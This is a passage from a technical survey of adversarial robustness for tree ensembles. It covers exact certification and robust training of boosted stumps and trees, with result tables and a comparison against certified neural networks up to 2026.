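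The training radius for cod-rna was probably too large. The robust model was trained for changes of up to 0.2, but an attacker needed changes of only 0.054 on average to fool it. When Chen, Wang and colleagues trained random forests on this dataset with the original method, the best validation accuracy was 79.5% at a radius of 0.2 and 91% at 0.03. Adding trees recovers some accuracy but reduces robustness. Between 20 and 200 trees, the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' robust cod-rna model rose from 81.0% to 92.5%, while its attack distance fell from 0.077 to 0.058, compared with 0.052 for the ordinary model at 200 trees.

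On MNIST, in contrast, the first 20 trees already had an attack distance of 0.330, ten times that of the ordinary model. The method trains every tree against the attacker, including those from the first rounds. Although it trains only for l∞, it also improved robustness in other norms, unlike Kantchelian and colleagues' hardening. On MNIST 2 vs. 6, the exact minimum rose from 0.721 to 1.843 in l₁ and from 0.182 to 0.781 in l₂.

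Some of the robust models used deeper trees than the ordinary ones, such as depth 6 instead of 4 on MNIST 2 vs. 6, because they needed the extra capacity to stay accurate. But tree depth alone doesn't explain the difference in robustness. Chen and colleagues also trained ordinary MNIST models of various depths, and all of them were much easier to evade than the robust ones.

Random forests benefited as well. On MNIST 2 vs. 6, the exact minimum for a forest of 1,000 trees rose from 0.121 to 0.341.

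### What exact measurements added

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, ran the integer program on ordinary and robust models supplied by Chen and colleagues. For ten-digit MNIST, the exact average distance was 0.014 for the ordinary model and 0.270 for the robust one. Both are well below the attack distances in the table, but the improvement is about nineteenfold instead of fivefold, because the attack had overestimated the ordinary model's robustness more. On HIGGS, the exact distances were 0.004 and 0.009, and the solver needed over an hour per point for the robust model.

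Zhang and colleagues tested both ordinary and robust models on nine datasets, and the robust model had the larger distance on eight of them. The exception was ijcnn1, where the average distance was 0.031 for the ordinary model and 0.022 for the robust one. Chen and colleagues had found a small improvement on this dataset, so the benefit there may depend on the particular model or test points.

Averages also don't show how many points remain vulnerable. Andriushchenko and Hein computed the exact robust test error of boosted trees trained with the robust score. It was lower than for ordinary trees on seven of eight two-class datasets. On MNIST 2 vs. 6 at ε = 0.3, for example, it fell from 89.6% to 6.9%. On the remaining dataset, which involved telling two traffic signs apart, it rose from 6.0% to 9.7%.

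They also tested the larger models that Chen and colleagues had published. The ten-digit MNIST model misclassified 2.0% of the test images without an attack, but its exact robust test error at ε = 0.3 was 31.2%. For the Fashion-MNIST model, the two error rates were 14.4% without an attack and 65.1% at ε = 0.1.

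## Mid-2019: exact robust training of boosted stumps

Chen and colleagues could measure the robustness of their boosted models only after training, because the robust split score ignores how an attack affects the earlier trees. Andriushchenko and Hein found a fast way to compute the exact worst-case loss of a whole ensemble of decision stumps, and a way to choose each new stump that minimises this loss.

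A single stump is a very weak classifier, but boosted stumps have long been used. They appeared in the original AdaBoost experiments, and their simplicity made real-time face detection possible. Each stump tests only one feature, which is useful for robustness.

### One small problem for each feature

For an l∞ attacker, moving one feature does not restrict how far the others can move. The stumps can therefore be grouped by the feature they test, and the attacker can do the most damage to each group separately. If G_k is the lowest contribution to the margin that the stumps on feature k can make, then:

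min { yF(x + δ) : |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every j } = G₁ + G₂ + … + G_d

G_k = min { Σ y·f_s(x + δ), over the stumps s that test feature k : |δ_k| ≤ ε }

The first line is an equation, whereas the tree-wise bound is only an inequality. The equality holds because no two groups share a variable, so the attacker can reach all the separate minima at once. This fails for deeper trees. In the earlier depth-2 example, an input reaches leaf D only if it meets conditions on both x₁ and x₂, so the leaf's value cannot be assigned to either feature alone.

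What remains is a set of problems in one variable. The stumps on one feature add up to a step function of that feature, which Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, call a "meta-stump". If m stumps test the feature, the function has at most m + 1 constant pieces, and the attacker can choose any piece that overlaps the interval from x_k − ε to x_k + ε. Andriushchenko and Hein's algorithm finds the lowest one as follows:

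1. Compute the group's contribution to the margin at the left end of the interval, x_k − ε.
2. Sort the thresholds that lie inside the interval.
3. Go through them from left to right, adding y·w_r at each one. This is the amount by which the margin changes when the feature crosses that stump's threshold.
4. Keep the smallest running total.

Sorting is the slowest step, so checking one input against T stumps takes O(T log T) time. The method is sound and complete, and requires no search over combinations.

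According to the slides for Andriushchenko and Hein's talk on the paper, linear classifiers were previously the only models that researchers could both certify and robustly train exactly. For a linear classifier, the attacker moves every feature by ε in the harmful direction, which lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A stump ensemble is more flexible because it can respond to each feature with any step function.

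The result depends on the norm. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that exact verification of stump ensembles is NP-complete when changing one feature uses up part of the budget for the others, as under l₁ or l₂. The result also depends on using stumps, which a conference reviewer of Andriushchenko and Hein's paper called "quite a restricted class of tree ensembles". A stump ensemble is a sum of one-variable functions, so it cannot represent a rule such as "positive if exactly one of these two features is high", which a tree of depth 2 learns easily.

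### An example with three stumps

Take a point x = (0.5, 0.4) with the true label +1, a radius of ε = 0.2 and these three stumps:

- f₁(x) = −0.5 + 1.0 · 1[x₁ ≥ 0.4]
- f₂(x) = 0.6 − 0.8 · 1[x₁ ≥ 0.6]
- f₃(x) = −0.2 + 0.7 · 1[x₂ ≥ 0.1]

Without an attack, the stumps return 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, so the margin is 1.6. The attacker can move x₁ anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and this interval contains the thresholds of both f₁ and f₂:

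| Value of x₁ | f₁ | f₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 0.3 up to 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| from 0.4 up to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The algorithm starts with 0.1 at the left end, adds 1.0 at the first threshold and subtracts 0.8 at the second. The smallest total is 0.1. The attacker can move x₂ anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6, which is always above the threshold at 0.1, so f₃ always contributes 0.5. The exact worst-case margin is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. This is positive, so the point is certified.

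Minimising each stump separately and adding the results gives a lower bound of −0.5 − 0.2 + 0.5 = −0.2, which is negative and so can't certify robustness. The bound is loose because f₁ reaches its minimum when x₁ is below 0.4 and f₂ when x₁ is at least 0.6, and no input satisfies both. The exponential loss is 0.20 at the original point and 0.55 in the true worst case, but the bound gives 1.22.

The bound fails here because f₁ steps up and f₂ steps down within the interval the attacker can reach. If all the stumps on a feature step in the same direction inside that interval, they reach their minima at the same end, and the bound is exact.

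### The nearest adversarial example

The same calculation gives the smallest change that flips a prediction. As the radius grows, the worst-case margin can change only when the attacker reaches another threshold, so an ensemble of T stumps has at most T radii to test. Andriushchenko and Hein try them in increasing order and stop at the first one that allows a wrong prediction. This takes O(T² log T) time in the worst case. Because a larger radius cannot raise the worst-case margin, a binary search over the sorted radii would need far fewer checks.

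In the example, the thresholds of f₁ and f₂ are both 0.1 away from the point, and the threshold of f₃ is 0.3 away. At a radius just over 0.1, the worst-case margin is 0.6, as before. At a radius just over 0.3, the attacker can also push x₂ below 0.1, which changes f₃'s contribution from 0.5 to −0.2 and the total to −0.1. The point is therefore robust for every radius up to 0.3.

Andriushchenko and Hein plotted the nearest adversarial examples for several MNIST digits. For ordinary boosted stumps, the changes were extremely small and sometimes invisible. For stumps trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3, the required change was usually slightly larger than 0.3. Both attacks altered only some of the pixels, because changing a pixel has no effect unless a stump tests it.

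### The worst case after adding a stump

Training requires computing the worst-case loss of the ensemble after adding a new stump whose values are still undecided. Suppose the new stump is w_l + w_r · 1[x_j ≥ b]. For each training point, the contributions G_k of all the other features stay the same, so only the problem for feature j has to be solved again.

The threshold b can divide the attacker's interval for feature j into a left and a right part. Let h_l be the smallest contribution that the existing stumps on feature j can make in the left part, and h_r the smallest in the right part. The algorithm finds both in the same way as G_k. The worst-case margin is then:

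Σ G_k over all features k ≠ j + y·w_l + m

The last term, m, depends on where the threshold lies:

| Position of b | Value of m |
|---|---|
| above x_j + ε, so the point always stays on the left | h_l |
| below x_j − ε, so the point always stays on the right | h_r + y·w_r |
| inside the interval, so the attacker can choose a side | the smaller of h_l and h_r + y·w_r |

Suppose we add a stump on x₁ with b = 0.55 to the three-stump ensemble. The existing stumps on x₁ contribute at least 0.1 to the left of 0.55 and at least 0.3 to the right, so the worst-case margin is 0.5 + w_l + min(0.1, 0.3 + w_r). If w_r is −0.1, the attacker still prefers the left side, where the total is 0.1 rather than 0.2, so the step down doesn't reduce the worst-case margin at this point. The right side becomes worse only when w_r falls below −0.2.

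The attacker's best side therefore depends on w_r, so the order of the two problems matters. The trainer must choose leaf values that work well against the worst attack on those values. The robust split score of Chen and colleagues instead uses the best leaf values for each placement of the ambiguous points, as if the trainer could choose the values after seeing the attack.

### Why the leaf values are easy to fit

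For a fixed feature and threshold, training chooses the w_l and w_r that minimise the total robust loss. This function has kinks because the attacker's choice changes with w_r. Andriushchenko and Hein prove that if the loss L is convex and decreasing in the margin, the robust loss is jointly convex in w_l and w_r, so any local minimum is also a global one.

For any fixed attack, the margin is a linear function of w_l and w_r plus a constant. The worst-case margin is the minimum of these functions over all allowed attacks, so it is concave. Applying a convex, decreasing loss to a concave function gives a convex function, and the sum over all training points is also convex. Any local minimum is therefore a global one. The lemma covers both the exponential and logistic losses.

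Andriushchenko and Hein find the minimum by coordinate descent, which means that they optimise one value while holding the other fixed, then switch, and repeat. With the exponential loss there is a formula for w_l. Set w_l to 0 for the moment, and let A be the total robust loss of the positive training points and B that of the negative ones. Changing w_l turns the total into A·exp(−w_l) + B·exp(w_l), which is lowest at:

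w_l = ½ ln(A / B)

For example, if A = 8 and B = 2, the best w_l is 0.69. Bisection then finds w_r by repeatedly halving the range that contains the minimum. Because the function is smooth in w_l, alternating between the two values can't get stuck at a kink, the way it can with some convex functions.

If every training point that can reach one side of the threshold has the same label, a larger leaf value on that side always lowers the loss, so the best value is infinite. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore limit the leaf values to a range around zero. A limit close to 1 worked best on validation data from several datasets, and they used 1 in all experiments. They report that the limit is also useful as regularisation, although the model usually needs more stumps before the validation error stops improving.

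### Candidate thresholds and the cost of an update

A training point switches between "always left", "attacker's choice" and "always right" only when the threshold b crosses an end of that point's interval. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore try thresholds just outside those ends, at x_ij − ε − ν and x_ij + ε + ν, where x_ij is the value of feature j for training point i and ν is a tiny positive number. With n training points, this gives at most 2n candidates per feature.

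Several neighbouring thresholds often share the lowest robust loss, so the algorithm takes the middle one, which leaves more room on both sides. In Andriushchenko and Hein's two-dimensional illustration, ordinary and robust stump ensembles both classify every training point correctly, but the ordinary ensemble's decision boundary passes very close to some of them.

For each of the 2n thresholds, the algorithm computes the worst case at all n training points, which takes O(T log T) time per point. Searching one feature therefore takes O(n² T log T) time, and the algorithm normally searches every feature before adding each stump.

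On MNIST 2 vs. 6, the roughly 9,500 training images left after setting aside a validation set could produce up to about 180 million combinations of threshold and image for each of the 784 pixels. The actual maximum is about 5 million, because a pixel has only 256 possible values and so at most 512 different candidate thresholds. Tabular data with finely graded values do not limit the number of thresholds in this way. In cod-rna, about 47,600 training points could produce 4.5 billion combinations for each of the eight features.

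A second reviewer of Andriushchenko and Hein's paper worried that the quadratic training time would be prohibitive for huge datasets. Later measurements support this concern. In 2025, Gerlach and colleagues compared the boosted stumps with other training methods, using one processor core and at most 10,000 records per dataset. Training the final model took between 11 seconds and 47 minutes, while two kinds of robust random forest took at most about 4 seconds.

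In return, the boosted method had the highest or joint highest adversarial accuracy on four of the six datasets. But its lead over the better of the two forests was at most two percentage points, and on a small wine dataset it was five points behind.

### What is optimal and what is not

Each update adds the stump that, of all stumps at the candidate thresholds, gives the lowest total robust loss on the training data when combined with the existing ensemble. The best stump can't increase that loss, since setting both of its values to zero would leave the ensemble unchanged. The limit on leaf values weakens this slightly, because the algorithm first finds the unrestricted optimum and then clips its leaf values to the allowed range.

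The finished ensemble has no such guarantee, because two stumps chosen together may work better than two chosen one after the other. The method also minimises the exponential loss, which is only a substitute for the number of points that an attacker can get misclassified. Even a perfect result on the training data would not ensure low robust error on new data.

The certificates don't depend on how good the training was. The exact check determines whether the finished ensemble is robust at each test point. It also works for ordinary boosted stumps and extends to more than two classes. With one score per class, the difference between the scores of the correct class and a rival is itself a stump ensemble, so the check runs once for each rival. Exact training is harder to extend because one attack affects the losses of all the classes at the same time, and Andriushchenko and Hein left that problem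 open.

### Results on eight datasets

Andriushchenko and Hein compared boosted stumps on eight two-class datasets. These were breast cancer, diabetes, cod-rna, MNIST 1 vs. 5, MNIST 2 vs. 6, sandals vs. sneakers from Fashion-MNIST, and two pairs of German traffic signs (speed limit 100 vs. roadworks, and speed limit 30 vs. 70). They trained up to 300 stumps and used a fifth of the training data to decide how many to keep. For diabetes and cod-rna, they chose smaller radii than Chen and colleagues had, so that a robust model could reach a test error comparable to an ordinary model's.

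Each cell below gives the ordinary test error followed by the exact robust test error, in per cent. The last column shows the exact method, and the column before it shows a variant that minimises the sum of the stumps' separate worst cases.

| Dataset | ε | Ordinary training | Chen and colleagues | Trained on the bound | Trained exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 2.9 / 98.5 | 8.8 / 16.8 | 4.4 / 10.9 | 5.1 / 10.9 |
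| Diabetes | 0.05 | 24.7 / 54.5 | 23.4 / 30.5 | 28.6 / 33.1 | 27.3 / 31.8 |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 4.7 / 42.8 | 11.6 / 23.2 | 11.2 / 22.4 | 11.2 / 22.6 |
| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 / 85.4 | 0.9 / 5.2 | 0.6 / 3.7 | 0.7 / 3.6 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.3 | 1.7 / 99.9 | 2.8 / 13.9 | 3.0 / 9.1 | 3.0 / 9.2 |
| Sandals vs. sneakers | 0.1 | 2.4 / 100 | 7.1 / 22.2 | 6.2 / 11.8 | 5.7 / 10.8 |
| Signs: 100 vs. roadworks | 8/255 | 1.1 / 9.9 | 2.0 / 11.8 | 2.8 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 6.7 |
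| Signs: 30 vs. 70 | 8/255 | 11.3 / 53.7 | 12.7 / 28.2 | 12.7 / 26.9 | 12.9 / 27.6 |

Ordinary boosted stumps were almost useless under attack on several datasets. Exact training lowered the robust error on breast cancer from 98.5% to 10.9%. On MNIST 2 vs. 6, it lowered the error from 99.9% to 9.2%, and training with the bound lowered it to 9.1%. Both kinds of training had a lower robust error than the method of Chen and colleagues on seven of the eight datasets. On the roadworks signs, exact training made the stumps more robust than ordinary training did, whereas Chen and colleagues' method made them less robust.

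The exception was diabetes, where the older method reached 30.5% and exact training 31.8%. This test set has only 154 points, so the difference is two people. The cod-rna test set has 271,617 points, so exact training's small advantage there (22.6% against 23.2%) is hard to attribute to chance in the test sample. The comparison does not isolate the effect of exact optimisation, because the two methods also use different loss functions and only Andriushchenko and Hein limit the leaf values.

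Exact robust training gave boosted stumps a higher ordinary test error than normal training on every dataset. The smallest increase was 0.2 percentage points, on MNIST 1 vs. 5. On cod-rna the error rose by 6.5 points, more than doubling. Compared with the older robust method, exact training gave a lower ordinary error on four datasets, the same error on one and a higher error on three.

The robust models chosen using validation data had two stumps for breast cancer and one for diabetes, so the diabetes classifier just compares one measurement with one threshold. The image models had between 83 and 274 stumps.

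Andriushchenko and Hein also tried adversarial training on stumps, following the adversarial boosting of Kantchelian and colleagues. They used an attack that repeatedly moves randomly selected features to the edges of the allowed box and keeps the moves that lower the margin. The resulting stumps had a higher robust error than the exactly trained ones on all eight datasets. The gap was large on MNIST 2 vs. 6 (22.5% against 9.2%) but only about one point on diabetes and on both pairs of traffic signs. Andriushchenko and Hein write that the method of Chen and colleagues also beats adversarial training by a large margin, but their own figures show the opposite on the breast cancer, sandals vs. sneakers and roadworks signs datasets.

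### How much the exact calculation was worth

Exact certification of all the cod-rna test points took 69 milliseconds, compared with 6.5 minutes for the integer program. Across the eight datasets, the new method was between 45 and 5,655 times as fast. The integer program still finished within 40 seconds on each of the other seven datasets, so it would have been fast enough for evaluating a finished stump ensemble. Speed matters much more during training, when the algorithm has to find the worst case for every training point at many candidate thresholds.

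Training on the exact worst case did not consistently improve robust error over training on the sum of the stumps' separate minima, which took about a quarter as long on average. Training on the sum gave a lower robust error on three datasets, the same on one and a higher one on four. The largest difference was 2.2 percentage points, on the roadworks signs.

The bound is easier to compute because the algorithm stores only one number for each training point, the sum of the existing stumps' minima. In the three-stump example that number is −0.2, and with a new stump at b = 0.55 the bound becomes −0.2 + w_l + min(0, w_r). The algorithm no longer needs h_l and h_r, and the sign of y·w_r alone determines which side is worse.

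For all eight models trained on the bound, the robust test error computed from the bound matched the exact one to the reported precision of 0.1 percentage points. A likely reason is that training on the bound counts the damage from opposing steps twice, as with f₁ and f₂ in the example, and so discourages the combinations that make the bound loose. Even for the exactly trained stumps, the two figures differed on only two datasets, by 0.1 points on MNIST 1 vs. 5 and by 0.7 points on sandals vs. sneakers.

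## Mid-2019: boosted trees trained on an upper bound

The exact method for stumps does not extend to deeper trees, which combine several features. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore train trees on the tree-wise bound, which had worked about as well as the exact loss on stumps.

### From a bound on the margin to a bound on the loss

Let δ* be the most damaging change that the attacker can make to an input x. At x + δ*, no tree can contribute less to the margin than its own lowest contribution anywhere in the attacker's box. Adding this up over all T trees gives:

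min yF(x + δ) = Σ y·f_t(x + δ*) ≥ Σ min y·f_t(x + δ) = G̃(x)

Each minimum is over all changes δ of at most ε per feature. A positive G̃(x) certifies the point. The two sides are equal exactly when a single change can give every tree its own worst output.

Finding one tree's minimum means checking which of its l leaves the attacker can reach, which takes O(l) time. An ensemble of 100 trees of depth 4 has at most 1,600 leaves, so computing a certificate takes at most 1,600 checks.

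Because the loss L falls as the margin rises, a lower bound on the margin gives an upper bound on the loss. When a new tree f joins the ensemble F, the robust loss at a training point satisfies:

max L(yF(x + δ) + y·f(x + δ)) ≤ L(G̃(x) + min y·f(x + δ))

Only the last term depends on the new tree, so with the exponential loss the earlier trees act as a fixed weight, exp(−G̃(x)), on each training point. Suppose a point has an ordinary margin of +2 but a bound of −1. Its weight is 2.7, so fitting the next tree strongly favours protecting it. Ordinary boosting would give it a weight of only 0.14, because the earlier trees already classify it correctly. The robust split score of Chen and colleagues also gives such points too little weight.

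### Growing one tree

Finding the best tree is NP-complete even without an attacker, so Andriushchenko and Hein grow each tree greedily from the root, as standard software does. At each node, the algorithm considers every training point that the attacker could push into that node. For each feature and threshold, it looks for the left value w_l and the right value w_l + w_r that minimise the bound on these points' total loss.

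Points more than ε away from the threshold stay on their side. The attacker sends the other positive points to the leaf with the lower value and the other negative points to the leaf with the higher value. The sign of w_r alone determines which leaf has the lower value, so the algorithm solves the problem once for each sign and keeps the better result. With the sign fixed, the leaf each point reaches is also fixed, and the best value for a leaf is ½ ln(A/B), where A and B are the total weights of the positive and negative points there, provided that the two leaf values agree with the assumed sign.

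The twelve-point node that exposed a weakness in Chen and colleagues' method shows the difference. Four negative points are certain to go left, four positive points are certain to go right, and two points of each class lie close to the threshold. If the right leaf has the higher value, the attacker sends the two nearby positives left and the two nearby negatives right, a placement that Chen and colleagues' four cases leave out. With equal weights, the best leaf values are −0.35 and +0.35, and the total loss is 11.3, barely below the loss of 12 without a split. The rival split, which puts three negatives alone on the left and has no points near its threshold, reduces the loss to 9.6 when leaf values are limited to between −1 and +1. The new algorithm therefore selects the rival split, which is safer.

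If an attacker can move a training point to either side of a split, the point belongs to both children. The search then continues in each child, so one training point can influence several leaves.

### Why the tree needs pruning

Because of this overlap, a split can look useful at its node and still harm the tree as a whole. The algorithm evaluates each node as if the attacker had to keep its points there, although the attacker may do more damage by sending them to another branch.

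Suppose the attacker can push five positive and five negative points into a node, each with weight 1. The best single value for the node is 0, which gives a loss of 10. Splitting the node could put four positives and one negative on one side, and one positive and four negatives on the other. The best leaf values would then be +0.69 and −0.69, and the node's total loss would fall to 8.

But if the attacker can also push the eight points that benefit from this split into other branches, where their contribution to the margin is −1, their worst case is the same with or without the split. The attacker can't push the other two points into another branch, and the loss of each rises from 1 to 2. The split therefore increases the bound for the whole tree by 2.

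Andriushchenko and Hein therefore prune each finished tree from the leaves upwards, using the bound for the whole tree to decide which splits to remove. In the extreme case, this leaves a stump with only the root split. The node and the whole tree are then the same, so the best leaf values cannot increase the bound. They report that pruning extremely rarely goes this far.

### What each new tree guarantees

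With pruning, each new tree lowers the sum of exp(−G̃) over the training points at the radius used in training, or leaves it unchanged if no split helps. The guarantee also holds with shrinkage, which multiplies each new tree by a factor α between 0 and 1 before adding it. The bound is convex in the leaf values, so its value with the shrunken tree is at most a weighted average of its values with the full tree and with no new tree. If the full tree lowers the bound, the shrunken tree does too.

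The exponential loss, exp(−G̃), is at least 1 whenever G̃ is zero or negative, so its average is also an upper limit on the share of training points without a certificate. If the average is 0.05, the attacker can fool the model on at most 5% of the training points.

The guarantee applies only to the upper bound on the training data. The true robust loss never exceeds this bound, but it can rise from one tree to the next while the bound falls. The number of certified training points also need not grow with every tree. Andriushchenko and Hein chose how many trees to keep by computing the bound on validation data. For Chen and colleagues' models they used the much slower exact solver, so they tried fewer ensemble sizes.

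### Training time and more than two classes

As with stumps, training on n points takes O(n²) time because of the number of combinations of threshold and training point, whereas XGBoost takes O(n log n). For 10,000 points, n² is roughly 750 times n log₂ n, before constant factors. Andriushchenko and Hein consider this increase relatively small for solving a much harder problem.

For K classes, Andriushchenko and Hein train K ensembles, each of which separates one class from all the others, and predict the class with the highest score. These K training problems are independent without an attacker, but an attacker's change to the input affects all K scores at once. They therefore allow the attacker a separate change for each ensemble, which makes the problems independent again and lets the ensembles train in parallel. This can only overstate the damage, so the total remains an upper bound on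 the robust loss.

Certification compares the correct class with each rival, as for stumps, but uses the tree-wise bound instead of the exact calculation.

### Results with trees of depth 4

Andriushchenko and Hein used the same eight two-class datasets as for stumps, with up to 150 trees of depth 4. For comparison, they also trained trees by adversarial training, adding examples from their random-search attack in every round. Each cell gives the ordinary test error followed by the exact robust test error, in per cent:

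| Dataset | ε | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Chen and colleagues | Trained on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7 / 81.0 | 0.0 / 27.0 | 0.7 / 13.1 | 0.7 / 6.6 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7 / 55.2 | 26.6 / 46.8 | 22.1 / 40.3 | 27.3 / 35.7 |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 3.4 / 41.6 | 10.9 / 24.8 | 10.2 / 24.2 | 6.9 / 21.3 |
| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 / 90.7 | 1.3 / 9.0 | 0.3 / 2.9 | 0.2 / 1.3 |
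| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.3 | 0.4 / 89.6 | 2.3 / 15.1 | 0.5 / 6.9 | 0.7 / 3.8 |
| Sandals vs. sneakers | 0.1 | 1.7 / 99.8 | 5.5 / 14.1 | 3.1 / 13.2 | 3.6 / 8.0 |
| Signs: 100 vs. roadworks | 8/255 | 0.9 / 6.0 | 1.0 / 8.4 | 1.5 / 9.7 | 2.6 / 4.7 |
| Signs: 30 vs. 70 | 8/255 | 14.2 / 31.4 | 16.2 / 26.7 | 11.5 / 28.8 | 13.8 / 20.9 |

For the ordinary cod-rna trees, the table uses the exact value from the paper's appendix. The 37.6% in the main results is the error that the attack found.

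Training on the bound gave the lowest robust error on all eight datasets. On breast cancer, the attacker could cause errors on 9 of the 137 test points, compared with 18 for Chen and colleagues' method and 37 for adversarial training. But the new trees had a higher ordinary error than Chen and colleagues' trees on five datasets, by as much as 5.2 percentage points on diabetes. On cod-rna, their ordinary error was lower too.

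As with stumps, the different loss function and the limit on leaf values may account for part of the improvement.

The robust trees also beat the exactly trained stumps on seven of the eight datasets, so the extra flexibility of trees helped more than an exact loss. The exception was diabetes, where the stumps' robust error was 31.8%. Increasing the trees' depth from 2 to 4 lowered the robust error on every dataset, but increasing it from 4 to 8 lowered the error on only three and raised it on four. On the roadworks signs, the error more than doubled, from 4.7% to 10.6%.

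### How close the bound comes to the exact error

The next table compares the exact robust test error with the error computed from the bound, which counts every uncertified point as vulnerable. The last two columns show how long it takes to check the robust trees on the whole test set.

| Dataset | Ordinary trees, exact / bound | Robust trees, exact / bound | Exact solver | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
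| Breast cancer | 81.0 / 81.8 | 6.6 / 6.6 | 5.8 s | 12 ms |
| Diabetes | 55.2 / 61.7 | 35.7 / 35.7 | 1.1 s | 3 ms |
| cod-rna | 41.6 / 47.1 | 21.3 / 21.4 | 31.9 min | 3.5 s |
| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | 90.7 / 96.0 | 1.3 / 1.4 | 3.7 min | 0.14 s |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 89.6 / 100 | 3.8 / 4.1 | 2.6 min | 0.10 s |
| Sandals vs. sneakers | 99.8 / 99.9 | 8.0 / 8.1 | 3.6 min | 0.14 s |
| Signs: 100 vs. roadworks | 6.0 / 6.1 | 4.7 / 4.7 | 1.4 min | 57 ms |
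| Signs: 30 vs. 70 | 31.4 / 32.6 | 20.9 / 21.4 | 2.4 min | 0.10 s |

For the robust trees, the share of test points that the bound certifies is always within half a percentage point of the share that are robust. The bound can be useless for ordinary trees. On MNIST 2 vs. 6 with ordinary training, it certified none of the 10.4% of test points that were robust. After training on the bound, 96.2% of all test points were robust and 95.9% were certified.

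The bound is exact at any point where the attacker can reach only one leaf of each tree. Ordinary training often puts thresholds very close to the data, so the attacker can reach several leaves in many trees, and the worst of these leaves often require contradictory feature values. Deeper trees test more features on each path, which allows more such contradictions. On cod-rna, the gap for ordinary trees was 2.2 points at depth 2, 5.5 at depth 4 and 12.3 at depth 8, although the deeper ensembles had fewer trees.

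Training on the bound moves thresholds away from the data and, as with stumps, discourages contradictory worst cases. But a small gap does not always mean that the trees fit the bound well. In sandals vs. sneakers, ordinary trees were vulnerable at 99.8% of the points, so even a very loose bound could add only about 0.2 percentage points.

The gap between the bound and the exact robust error was larger with ten classes. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the exact robust error was 12.5% and the bound was 15.8%. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, they were 23.2% and 25.9%. The gap was probably larger because each comparison between two classes adds up the separate worst cases of twice as many trees, and these trees could be up to 30 levels deep. The exact solver took 5.5 days for MNIST and 3.3 days for Fashion-MNIST, while computing the bound took less than five seconds for each.

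### Against the certified networks of 2019

Andriushchenko and Hein compared these ten-class models with convolutional neural networks, the standard type for images, trained to be certifiable. They also included CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The certified error is the share of test images without a certificate.

| Dataset and ε | Model | Test error | Certified error |
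|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Wong and colleagues | 13.52% | 26.92% |
| | Xiao and colleagues | 2.67% | 19.32% |
| | Boosted trees | 2.68% | 12.46% |
| | Gowal and colleagues | 1.66% | 8.05% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Wong and Kolter | 21.73% | 34.53% |
| | Croce and colleagues | 14.50% | 30.70% |
| | Boosted trees | 14.15% | 23.17% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Xiao and colleagues | 59.55% | 79.73% |
| | Wong and colleagues | 71.33% | 78.22% |
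| | Boosted trees | 58.46% | 74.69% |
| | Dvijotham and colleagues | 59.38% | 70.79% |
| | Gowal and colleagues | 50.51% | 67.96% |

The trees' certified errors on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST come from the exact solver. The fast bound alone would give 15.8% and 25.9%, which would not change the ranking.

The trees did well for models that compare single pixels with thresholds, but their certificates cover only small changes in brightness. Andriushchenko and Hein warn that shifting the traffic-sign images by a few pixels would ruin their two-class trees, which rely on a few positions in the image. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so it handles such shifts better.

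### Certified networks in 2025 and 2026

The best network in that comparison, by Gowal and colleagues, used interval bound propagation (IBP). This method takes the range of values that the attacker can give each pixel and calculates the resulting range of every unit, layer by layer, up to the output. Like the tree-wise bound, it is sound but can combine worst cases that cannot occur together. If one unit outputs x and another −x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their sum is always 0, but IBP gives it a range of −2 to 2. In a network, these inflated ranges carry over from each layer to the next, whereas the tree-wise bound is exact for each tree and loses precision only in the final sum.

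*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retrained six certified methods on the same network architecture and tuned each one systematically. AD-CERT, one of the newest methods, was introduced in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). It combines the IBP loss with a second loss that trains the network to reproduce, on attacked images, the predictions that an adversarially trained network makes on the original images.

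*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness (2022)* introduced SortNet, a different architecture designed so that no output score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. The attacker therefore cannot change the class if the top score leads the next by more than 2ε. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that networks of this kind can certify a prediction with a single ordinary evaluation.

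These are the certified errors on the two datasets that current benchmarks share with the 2019 comparison:

| Model | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, 2019 | 12.46% | 74.69% |
| IBP, Gowal and colleagues | 8.05% | 67.96% |
| IBP, retrained by Mao and colleagues | 6.20% | 64.72% |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 6.02% | 64.16% |
| SortNet | 6.60% | 59.61% |

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) lowered SortNet's error on CIFAR-10 to 58.22% by adding ten million generated images to the training data (*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*). The 2019 trees now trail the best network by 6.4 percentage points on MNIST, up from 4.4, and by 16.5 points on CIFAR-10, up from 6.7.

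Some recent network results are probably slightly overstated. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test set. In their own experiments, tuning on separate validation data instead always gave worse results on CIFAR-10.

### Were the networks over-regularised?

Andriushchenko and Hein took their comparison as a strong sign that certified networks were "over-regularized", particularly at large l∞ radii. Regularisation is any pressure during training that keeps a model simple. Certified training adds this pressure because a network's bounds are tight only if its weights satisfy strong constraints. They thought it had made the networks no better than simple trees.

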